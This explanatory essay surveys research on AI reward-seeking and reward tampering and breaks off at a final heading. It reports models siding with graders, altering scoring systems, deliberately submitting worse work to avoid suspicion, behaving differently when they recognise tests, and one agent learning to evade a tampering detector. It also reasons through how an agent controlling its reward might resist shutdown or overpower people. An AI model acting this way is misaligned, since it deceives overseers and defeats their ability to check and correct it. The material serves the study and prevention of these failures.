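A model can act on a belief without writing it down, so its written reasoning doesn't reliably show its motives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

Researchers began with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and forum posts in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards double quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then asked both copies to write code. If each copy uses the style that the grader rewards in its training documents, the model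 gives the grader more weight than the leadership.

The experiment needs two opposed preferences because in early trials, when the documents covered only one authority, models assumed that the others agreed with it. A model told only that the grader likes double quotation marks might use them to please the user. The researchers used documents instead of a line in the prompt because models often treat such a line as a trick. One recent model that saw the conflict in its prompt decided it was being tested and sided with the user.

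Researchers tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the user and one the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from before safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, each later checkpoint sided more strongly with the grader. The model's behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. The trend toward the grader was clear in some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain in others.

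A second experiment was about honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The 9 per cent figure is more revealing, because the late checkpoint gave up the task in the other 91 per cent of runs even though the documents described a leadership that wanted it finished. It apparently did so because it thought honesty would score better.

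This result comes closer than any earlier one to the evidence that Turner said would prove him wrong. But the model only did what it thought the grader wanted, and didn't try to influence the reward signal itself. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since the early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set. The result also comes from a single training run, at a stage that no customer ever used.

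Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to alter the tests. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to both, using one of the style preferences. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after the training. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to alter them.

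### Reflexes and pursuit

A model might cheat because it is pursuing reward or because it has picked up a habit that used to be rewarded. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" and argues that much of what annoys users belongs to the first kind. For example, models often exaggerate their success. A user can tell the model not to, and it will agree and then do it again. A model that was trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool a careless judge, ought to change its approach after learning that the old one had failed.

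Schoen replied that the reflex view keeps losing support, and cited the experiments on beliefs about graders. The essay's author accepts those experiments and agrees that models in some settings adapt to what they think a grader wants, but doubts that the same motive explains their behaviour in everyday work, so the disagreement is narrower than its tone suggests. A commenter offered a plausible way to reconcile the two positions. When a model can easily guess the scoring rule, as with visible unit tests, it may try as hard as it can to satisfy it. When the grader is complex and the task resembles real work, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants.

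If that is right, the same model could be a reward-seeker on a programming test and an ordinary assistant an hour later. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a certain kind of situation.

### The newest models

Since spring 2026, developers have looked inside their models, as well as at what the models write, for signs that they are aware of a grader. Anthropic found signs of this awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. For its successor, Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports about 24 per cent, but only for coding tasks that were especially easy to cheat on. In 6 per cent of episodes, the model actively exploited the grader. The awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work rather than the code itself.

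Anthropic's researchers also weakened Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training tasks. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that the representation was helping the model earn reward.

Leading models do sometimes tamper outright with their reward, though few cases are known. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases in which the model altered a scoring system so that it always returned perfect marks. In a third case, the model had obtained the correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

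It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, one with an exception for OpenAI's models and the other for Anthropic's, and a third that found the opposite. In the latest comparison, the leading companies' models cheated less. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the testing firm Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios, five times for each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, however. One of its examples is an agent that freed up disk space by deleting a file another team was using, which is bad work but not really an attempt to capture a reward.

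Low rates are also harder to interpret if models recognise the tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in about 10 per cent of runs overall, against about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. On one task where it cheated more often, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 may have been trying to look good, or it may have taken the line as a hint about what the task was for. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

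At first peralice thought the scoring had wrongly flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. But the code used different numbers from the ones in the account.

Anthropic audited the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2 using tools that read the model's internal states. According to Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the auditors judged that the model treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic hardly says whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

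## What would an agent do once it controlled its reward?

When a language model rewrites its scoring program, its task usually ends soon afterwards, so we can't learn much from such cases about how an agent would behave with lasting control of its reward. Some people expect such an agent to set its reward to the maximum and do nothing more, which would make it useless to its designers but harmless. Others expect it to defend its reward against anyone who might take it away, including the people who could switch it off.

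### The case for an inert agent

A superintelligent agent that could directly increase its recorded reward would seem to have little reason to turn the world into paperclips. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, an online post by a self-described occasional reader of safety research, suggests that the agent would "brick" itself, meaning that it would stop responding to commands and lose interest in everything else. Better safeguards would only delay this, because a more intelligent agent would get past them. Joscha Bach's "Lebowski theorem" similarly states that no superintelligent AI will take on a task that is harder than hacking its own reward function.

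The critic's calculations give this prediction some support. Once an agent has fixed its reward at 1 and its critic's estimates have adjusted to match, the prediction error is 0 whatever the agent does, so learning no longer favours one action over another. But the agent wouldn't necessarily stop moving. With an error of 0, learning wouldn't change the can-collecting robot's habits either, so it might go on collecting cans for some time.

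An agent could also damage its own planner. The reward program, the critic and the planner may all run on one computer, so a careless edit to one could break the others. An agent would be most at risk if it gained access to its own code before it understood it. In the *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent agrees to give up its ability to act purposefully in exchange for a very high reward.

An agent that went inert after seizing its reward would be an obvious failure. Its designers would presumably switch it off and try other designs until they had an agent that didn't disable itself. So even if most agents would go inert, the ones people ended up using might not.

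### The survival agent

An agent that receives a constant reward still has reason to prefer some plans over others, unless the reward is certain to continue. Two plans might both give a reward of 1 at the next step, but one might make the agent much more likely to still be receiving its reward a year later. An agent that still predicts future rewards would prefer that plan.

Everitt and colleagues use the term "survival agent" for the most worrying result of this preference. Once their chess-playing agent has made its utility function always return 1, it may care only about surviving to enjoy its "deluded rewards". They describe computer viruses as very simple survival agents, which are already hard to stop. They also accept that the chess agent might not care about being shut down, but they don't work out when each result would occur.

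Ring and Orseau had described the survival agent more formally in 2011. They gave a reinforcement-learning agent the delusion box, which lets it choose what it observes, and allowed the outside world to rewrite the agent's code. They defined a survival agent as one that scores 1 at each step when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In the case they analysed, the only alternative code was a "simpleton" program that always took the same action and made the box show a reward of 0.

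The best reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to show 1, so it receives 1 while its code is intact and 0 after anyone replaces it. The survival agent scores every possible future the same way, so the two agents behave identically. The argument is sound for this case, but it covers only an agent that already knows how its world works. The setup also gives the simpleton a reward of 0, which guarantees that losing control reduces the agent's reward.

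Survival wouldn't have to involve violence. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent pursuing a goal might look for a safe situation in which to use the box, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The choice would depend largely on what threatened the agent. Bengio and colleagues point out that it would need electricity and replacement parts for its computer, which might lead it to seek control over much of the economy. If robots couldn't yet do the necessary work, it would still need human workers, and it might pay them or covertly influence their leaders.

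The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person onto its camera. The agent becomes addicted to this as a person might to heroin, but its thinking isn't impaired. It might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph.

### What security is worth

A short calculation shows how much an agent would gain from making its reward safer. Suppose it receives 1 at every step, and at each step it has a chance q of losing control for good, after which it receives 0. The value V of its position is the reward it gets now plus the discounted value of still being in control at the next step:

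V = 1 + γ(1 − q)V

Solving for V gives

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − q))

| Chance of losing control at each step | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 9.99 | 909 |
| 0.001% | 9.999 | 990 |
| None | 10 | 1,000 |

Cutting the chance from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the value by only 8 per cent for the impatient agent, but makes it more than five times as high for the patient one. Suppose the only way to make that cut is a single risky move, such as overpowering the people who hold the off switch. The impatient agent would attempt it if the chance of losing everything were below about 7 per cent, while the patient agent would attempt it even at 80 per cent.

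If a defence involves no danger, even the impatient agent has a reason to build it. An agent that has fixed its reward at 1 receives that reward whatever it does, so it loses none by spending time on defence. By contrast, a robot that earns its reward by collecting cans loses some reward whenever it stops to build a fence.

An agent could also defend its reward and then stop acting. The patient agent's position would be worth 91 if it shut down its own planning while the chance of interruption was 1 per cent. It would be worth 500 if the agent first built a separate guard program that cut the chance to 0.1 per cent. Its designers might then find the agent inactive while the guard program was still very active.

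Michael Cohen, who developed the example of the agent with a camera pointed at a magic box, thinks the agent would never stop seeking more security. He told the University of Oxford that an agent can always use more energy to protect its sensors, and "it always will". In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that might damage the agent's camera. They conclude that people would have to compete with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth, and would have none left to live on if they lost.

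In his interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen imagines an agent that is almost certain to receive the maximum reward for the next million years. The chance that something goes wrong is one in a million, and a defence against comets would reduce it to one in ten million. With a million equally weighted steps, the defence is worth at most 0.9 of one step's reward. People would never spend a fortune on so small an improvement, because they have other uses for the money. This agent has no other use for its energy, and Cohen says it is unclear how anyone would make it dislike spending energy.

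But "always" is too strong. The agent could always gain something from a lower risk, since the values in the table approach their limit without reaching it, but every project also brings risks of its own. The comet defence wouldn't be worth building if the work had even a one-in-a-million chance of causing the loss it was meant to prevent. Cohen accepts a version of this point, and expects an agent that is nearly certain of its reward to become wary of doing anything untried, such as taking its own computer apart. But this may not help people much, because the agent could take over most of their energy supply long before it became so cautious.

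The agent might also misjudge its risk. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proved that the ideal agent AIXI becomes ever more confident that it will survive, whatever the true danger, because all its evidence comes from steps that it survived. An agent like this might stop adding defences too early. It might still keep the defences it had, because it can go on believing that a different course of action would kill it.

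### When there is nothing to protect

Some agents would gain nothing from security even if they judged their risk correctly. The simplest example is an agent with a discount factor of 0, which cares only about its next reward. Its position is worth 1 whatever the value of q, so it has no reason to prevent a later interruption.

The range of possible rewards also affects whether an agent avoids death. Martin and colleagues define death as the point after which an agent observes nothing and takes no actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, death is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 for ever. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and it can expect some reward by living, but seeks death if its rewards are always negative. Subtracting 1 from every reward can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one,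 even though it doesn't change which of the agent's ordinary tasks earns the most reward.

Suppose an agent's rewards run from −1 to 0, and it seizes control of its reward and fixes it at 0. It would have no reason to resist shutdown, which would also bring it 0. But if its designers planned to restore the old reward program, under which it earned an average of −0.5 per step, the agent would try to stop them, and might even switch itself off to avoid this.

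Limiting the size of each reward removes only some of the danger. With no limit, the agent could always want a larger number. *Why just make an agent which cares only about binary rewards* gives the example of an agent converting the universe into a giant device for representing one. An agent whose reward can only be 0 or 1 has no use for such a device, but it would still want to seize control to improve its chances of getting a 1, unless doing so was too dangerous. Limiting the total reward over the agent's lifetime would reduce the danger further. An agent that could never collect more than 100 points would have no reward left to protect once it was sure it had them all.

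Agents also differ in whether they care about the reward they will receive later or judge the future only by their present goal. Suppose the chess agent's utility function already returns 1 in every situation, and the designers want to restore the original, under which it would average 0.5 per step. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the goal it will have then. At γ = 0.9, it expects a total of 10 if left alone and 5 if repaired, so it resists. An agent that judges every step by its present function assigns 1 to each, even after the repair. It values both futures at 10 and has no reason to interfere. It might still resist permanent shutdown if it counted only the steps at which it was running.

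Like the hedonistic agent, an accurate critic gives a low score to any future in which people restore the reward program. For a patient actor-critic agent with positive rewards and such a critic, the more likely prediction is therefore that the agent would defend its control of the reward.

### What the critic makes of a new world

A real critic might be inaccurate, because seizing control would put the agent in situations unlike any in its training. Byrnes says in *Reward button alignment* that it is hard to know what his button-loving agent would do with power. It might force people to press the button over and over, or drug them so that they wanted to. It might build a robot to press the button, or build more buttons and connect them all to itself. He thinks it would probably want to kill most or all people to protect this arrangement, but it might instead "domesticate" them into a species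 of enthusiastic button-pressers.

Byrnes is unsure what the agent would do, because it would choose its plan using a critic that learning can correct only after the agent acts, and it is hard to predict how any learned function will extrapolate to something new. Later experience would correct many of the critic's mistakes, but not if the agent had done something irreversible, such as rewriting itself, or had deliberately avoided the situation the critic misjudged.

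If the agent has only ever seen human hands press the button, and its critic scores a human press at 1 and a robot's press at 0.2, the agent would have a strong reason to keep people alive and pressing. But if a robot pressed the button once by accident and the reward arrived, the score for a robot's press would rise to 0.6 at a learning rate of 0.5, and two more presses would bring it to 0.9. One accident could therefore lead to the agent having much less reason to keep people alive.

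An agent cannot learn to avoid permanent shutdown by experiencing it. The can-collecting robot loses points when its battery goes flat, so its critic would learn to give low scores to a failing battery. If the robot seized its reward, it might guard its charger but ignore a person reaching for the off switch. To recognize that danger, it would have to predict what happens when someone presses the switch, and its critic would have to give a low score to a future it had never experienced.

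## Can an agent be designed with no reason to tamper?

An agent that has seized its reward may fight to keep it, so it would be better to build one that never had a reason to seize it. A clever enough agent can get past locks and guards, but making an agent more capable doesn't make tampering more attractive if it gains nothing by it. Everitt and colleagues (2021) compared several designs meant to remove the incentive to tamper, using one small grid as a running example. They worked out what an ideal agent of each design would do there, but didn't train any agents.

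### Rocks and diamonds

The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around the grid by walking into them. Its designers want it to bring diamonds, but no rocks, to a goal area. At each step it receives

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

where d and r are settings that can each be +1 or −1. These two settings determine the reward function, and the agent can reach them. Each has a tile in the grid, and the agent flips a setting by stepping on its tile. The user stands on another tile. When the agent walks over that tile, the user puts both settings right, with d = +1 and r = −1.

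The settings start out wrong, with d = −1 and r = +1, so at first the agent earns reward for rocks. The designers assume that the agent will pass the user, who stands beside its starting square, and that it will keep off the setting tiles. But nothing forces it to do either, and it has room to walk around the user.

Suppose the agent has time to bring in one rock, one diamond or both. Its reward per step depends on the settings:

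| In the goal area | Faulty settings | Both settings at +1 | Correct settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A standard reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises the reward it will actually receive, pursues the reward of 2. It walks around the user, steps once on the diamond tile to make d positive, and collects both kinds of object. By the designers' standards this is worth 0, because the rock cancels out the diamond.

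### Reading the diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyse this with a causal influence diagram, which is a drawing of what can affect what in a decision. Squares stand for the agent's actions, diamond shapes for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square marks something the agent knows when it acts. In the diagram of the grid, two kinds of path lead from an action to a reward:

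action → contents of the goal area → reward

action → reward function → reward

The designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the contents of the goal area, but it can also earn reward by changing the reward function.

Reward can give an agent a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to a reward. If the path continues only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the thing is to get better information from it. For example, most people can gain from influencing a weather forecast only by making it more accurate, because changing the forecast doesn't change the weather.

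An arrow means "can affect", so a missing path rules out a reason to tamper, but a path can exist without giving the agent one. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every situation, the path through it would remain, but the agent would gain nothing by tampering with it.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

An agent can score every plan with its current reward function, much as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. In the grid, this means using the current d and r throughout, so flipping a setting no longer adds anything directly to a plan's score.

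The settings still matter because the agent consults them again whenever it makes a new plan. It might push a rock into the goal area and later, after a correction, push it out again to make room for a diamond. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency. We will call an agent of this design change-aware if it takes time-inconsistency into account when planning, and change-blind if it does not.

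The change-aware agent is the same as the realistic agent of the 2016 theorems. Under its current reward settings, a rock is worth 1 per step and a diamond −1. By those settings, it predicts that it will deliver a rock and score 1 per step if it avoids the user, start delivering diamonds and score −1 if it passes the user, and deliver both objects and score 0 if it steps on the diamond tile. It therefore avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks. The agent never alters its reward function, but it has still tampered by Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the designers assumed that it would pass the user.

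The change-blind agent plans as if it will follow its present settings forever. It expects to deliver a rock whether or not it passes the user, so it has no reason to take the longer route around the user. It walks past the user, the settings change, and it gathers diamonds from the next step on.

This success depends partly on the layout. A change-blind agent neither avoids nor looks for the user. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would go on gathering rocks. The agent would also walk over a setting tile if one lay on its shortest route.

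These predictions rest on assumptions that correspond to missing arrows in the diagram.

| Assumption | What it rules out | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function is private | The reward function affects the world other than through the agent's actions | Other agents can read it, so the agent edits it to persuade them that it will cooperate |
| The reward function is uninformative | The agent learns how the world works by looking at its reward function | The user's response to a changed setting reveals something useful, so the agent changes it to find out |
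| Only the state of the world counts | The reward depends on what the settings are at the time | The designers add a bonus for having d at +1, so the agent heads for the diamond tile |

If all three assumptions hold, the change-aware agent's only reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. The change-blind agent has no reason to influence its reward function at all if the function is private and only the state of the world counts. This result doesn't require the remaining assumption, provided the agent plans as if it will never look at its later reward functions.

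### Which algorithms ignore interference?

Whether an agent foresees interference can depend on a detail of its learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt studied a related problem in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, where a supervisor may replace the agent's chosen action with another one. Temporal-difference learning corrects an estimate using the estimate for what comes next, and algorithms differ in what they take "next" to mean:

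- Q-learning assumes that the agent will take whichever next action it currently rates highest.
- Virtual Sarsa picks the next action from the agent's own policy, even if the supervisor then replaces it.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happened, including any replacement.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that collect the most reward.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa eventually learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered. Their proof covers versions that store a separate estimate for every situation and action.

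They also tested the algorithms on a task in which the agent chooses between a simulated job and a real one. It can do either job honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Honest work earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses the real job, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent loses 3 points.

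| Algorithm | Job it chooses | What it does in the simulation | What it tries in the real job | Reward for its chosen job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

The results were the same in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies found a policy that cheats only when the supervisor isn't checking. Q-learning kept getting caught, so it earned very little reward, but its flaw was obvious. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable for that reason.

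However, an algorithm that ignores interference can also let an agent impair itself. In a grid with an off switch, agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while those trained with the other two algorithms disabled it. In another grid, the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents drank whisky that made their later moves unreliable, and the other two didn't. Designers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both grids by choosing what counts as interference. If they record the move a drunken agent intended instead of the one it made, a Q-learning agent can learn that whisky makes its moves unreliable.

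Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be naturally change-blind and some forms of Sarsa naturally change-aware. Change-blindness alone wouldn't make ordinary Q-learning safe in the rocks and diamonds example, because it learns from the reward it receives. If it once flipped the diamond setting and got more reward, it would learn to do it again. To be safe, it would also have to score later situations with its present settings.

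### Finding out what the user wants

A change-blind agent accepts corrections but can't plan for them. For example, it might keep stacking rocks even if the user is due to explain in an hour that rocks are bad. Other designs let the agent expect to learn more about its goal without giving it a reason to influence what it learns.

A direct-learning agent tries to maximise the intended reward, whatever that turns out to be, and treats the user's actions as evidence of what it is. One version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. A direct-learning agent would gain nothing by flipping a setting tile, because it isn't trying to maximise the reward that the settings produce.

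Suppose the agent is 60 per cent sure that the user wants rocks and 40 per cent sure that the user wants diamonds. Delivering rocks from the start is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per step, or 2 over ten steps. If the agent first spends two steps consulting a reliable user, it can deliver the right object for the other eight steps and earn 8. It therefore goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that the user wants diamonds, and gathers them.

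The three assumptions now apply to the user's feedback instead of the reward function. If they hold, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. Making feedback more informative usually helps, but an agent might do it by forcefully interrogating the user.

A greater weakness is that the designers have to tell the agent how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants. The agent can't learn this from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. If the designers assumed that people mostly act in ways that serve their goals, the agent would still treat the user's answers as good evidence after confusing or coercing the user. An agent that wrongly believed the user answered at random would stay 60 per cent sure about rocks and ignore a valid correction.

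A programmer could also easily build the wrong agent by accident. They might have the agent form its best guess about the intended reward from the evidence so far, then score all its plans with that guess. This agent would be change-blind and would see no value in asking the user anything. A true direct learner has to work out, for each plan, what it would learn while carrying it out.

In the counterfactual design, the agent maximises the reward function it would have now if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy from the start. This avoids having to specify how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. In the grid, the harmless policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user changes the settings, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds. It then gathers diamonds, and flipping a tile wouldn't change its goal.

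This works if the agent can learn how people update its reward function, and if they would update it the same way in the imagined history. It fails when a correction depends on something that happened only in the real history. Suppose the user sees that the agent is cracking the diamonds by pushing them, and tells it to stop. In the imagined history, the agent just stands beside the user, so no diamond cracks and the user says nothing. The agent may therefore disregard the instruction. Both designs can also need a lot of computation.

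Both are meant to achieve what Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call an uninfluenceable learning process, in which facts about the world, rather than the agent's own actions, determine what the agent learns to want. Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker gives the child a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal. If the parents always agree, asking either of them only reveals a goal that was already settled.

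An agent can have a reason to tamper even if it cannot shift its goal on average. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and whose goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can switch to the opposite goal, which is for its own side to lose. Either way, there is an even chance that it will want white to win, so switching does not change its goal on average. But the agent still switches, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

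### Fake diamonds

An agent with no reason to change its reward function may still have a reason to feed it false information. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it last saw in the goal area. Whenever it steps on a certain tile, it adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. A standard agent fills its view with fake diamonds and then goes to look at the goal area.

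The pictures work like the delusion box, but they also hide things the agent may need to see. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent would have a stronger reason to tamper, because it could cover that camera and keep its own view clear.

One remedy is to base the reward on everything the agent has done and seen. In this grid, the reward function could give a reward only if the agent went one step up, then right, and then stopped, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but the approach is impractical because designers who already knew the right moves could simply program them. It also can't prevent the agent from tampering with the reward function itself, because the original function can't penalize anything after the agent has replaced it.

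Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes another remedy: basing the reward on the agent's beliefs, as with the cleaning robot that might close its eyes. But those beliefs are numbers in a predictive model, and further learning can change what the numbers mean. A pair such as (0.9, 0.1) might mean "probably a diamond" today and "probably a rock" after an update. A change-aware agent may therefore try to stop its predictive model from improving, while a change-blind one has no reason to interfere with it.

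The reward function also has to read the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can gain reward from beliefs that the function misreads. The beliefs have to reflect the real diamonds too. In the grid they can, because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it by adding a fifth fake object, which removes all the fakes. If a picture permanently covered a lens, keeping track of what was behind it would not improve the predictions of a model trained only to predict what the agent will see.

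### Barring evidence that is too good

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent an agent from faking evidence without listing all the ways it might do so. Their agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. For every situation an action might lead to, it calculates B, the probability of receiving a certain reward there, and C, its current belief about how likely the true utility function is to give the situation that value. The agent may only take actions for which B and C match, as they should when its sensor works properly. If it plans to jam the sensor at 1, B for a reward of 1 is nearly 100%, while C is usually much lower.

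Suppose a chess-playing agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. It is sure that an undecided game is worth 0. Without the restriction, its best plan is to lose on purpose and jam the sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss would convince it that losing is good, so it gives this plan a value of 1. With the restriction, it can't use the plan, and losing is worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so it prefers to leave the game undecided.

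Everitt and Hutter proved that, under this restriction, the agent's calculation depends only on how good it currently believes each outcome to be, not on the reward it expects to receive. They tested this on a toy model with 20 situations, each combining one of five states of the world with one of four sensor conditions. A standard agent always chose a situation where the sensor was stuck at its maximum reading. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only situations with an accurate sensor.

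The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, so it doesn't apply directly to an agent that goes on learning. It also assumes that B and C match whenever the sensor is accurate, which the designers have to arrange. They could do this by calibrating C in situations where they are certain that nobody has touched the sensor. In the toy model, two well-chosen situations were enough. The restriction also doesn't rule out every faulty sensor. A sensor jammed at 0 passes the test in any situation the agent is sure is worth 0, although the agent has no reason to jam it.

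Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, considered an agent that might change the people who judge it. If the agent always uses people's latest values, it gains by making them easier to please. If it plans with their values from a fixed date, but its program is meant to keep updating that date, it may delete the code that does the updating. Hibbard's compromise uses current values but assigns 0 to any action that makes people rate the same events more highly. For example, an action that raises people's rating of a course of events from 0.4 to 0.9 scores 0, because the increase comes from a change in the people.

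This rule seems too broad, since it would also give no credit for teaching somebody to enjoy music. The agent applies the rule to past actions, so it works only if the agent generalizes correctly to new ones. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would, and thought safety claims might have to rest on statistical confidence instead.

### Rating an action the agent didn't take

In ordinary training, an action that tampers with feedback can corrupt the feedback on that same action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to separate the two. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and only the rated action becomes more or less likely in future. The supervisor rates an action's overall merit, including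 its long-term effects, so the agent doesn't have to add up later rewards.

Suppose the agent works or tampers with equal probability. The supervisor gives working a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but whenever the agent tampers, it adds 10 to whatever rating comes back. There are four equally likely combinations:

| What the agent does | What the supervisor rates | Rating the agent receives |
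|---|---|---|
| Works | Working | 1 |
| Works | Tampering | 0 |
| Tampers | Working | 11 |
| Tampers | Tampering | 10 |

The average rating is 6 for working and 5 for tampering. Tampering has inflated both averages equally, so working is still ahead by 1, and on average training favours it. If the agent were rated only on what it had just done, working would get 1 and tampering 10.

The guarantee depends on tampering having the same effect on every rating. It fails if an action can raise only its own rating, for example by persuading the supervisor that tampering is good. If tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, and the agent tampers with probability p, the average rating is 10p for tampering and 1 for working. Training then favours working only while p is below 10 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method often still works when such actions are rare enough, but they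 didn't prove it. If tampering fixed every rating at the same number, the ratings would contain no information, so no method could learn from them.

They tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues described in *REALab* (2020). The feedback that the agent learns from is a number stored as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push the blocks or carry them away. Moving one block spoils a single reading, and moving the other spoils all later ones. The task is to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode.

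Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored number was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, rated on its own actions | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, rated on separate actions | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, rated on its own actions | 18% | 13.4 |
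| Policy gradient, rated on separate actions | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes, which gives a baseline for accidents. The policy-gradient agent, which adjusts its policy directly, did no worse than this baseline when the supervisor rated separate actions. But most of the improvement over the standard agent came from using approval and not planning for later reward. Rating separate actions then cut the remaining tampering by half or more.

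The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. It spun between the two blocks, nudging each one a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off.

These results depend on a supervisor that no real project would have. The ratings came from a neural network that was trained on the true reward and could accurately rate any action without human effort. A person would have to judge actions the agent never took and foresee their long-term effects. Training also took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

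### Protecting the goal or accepting correction

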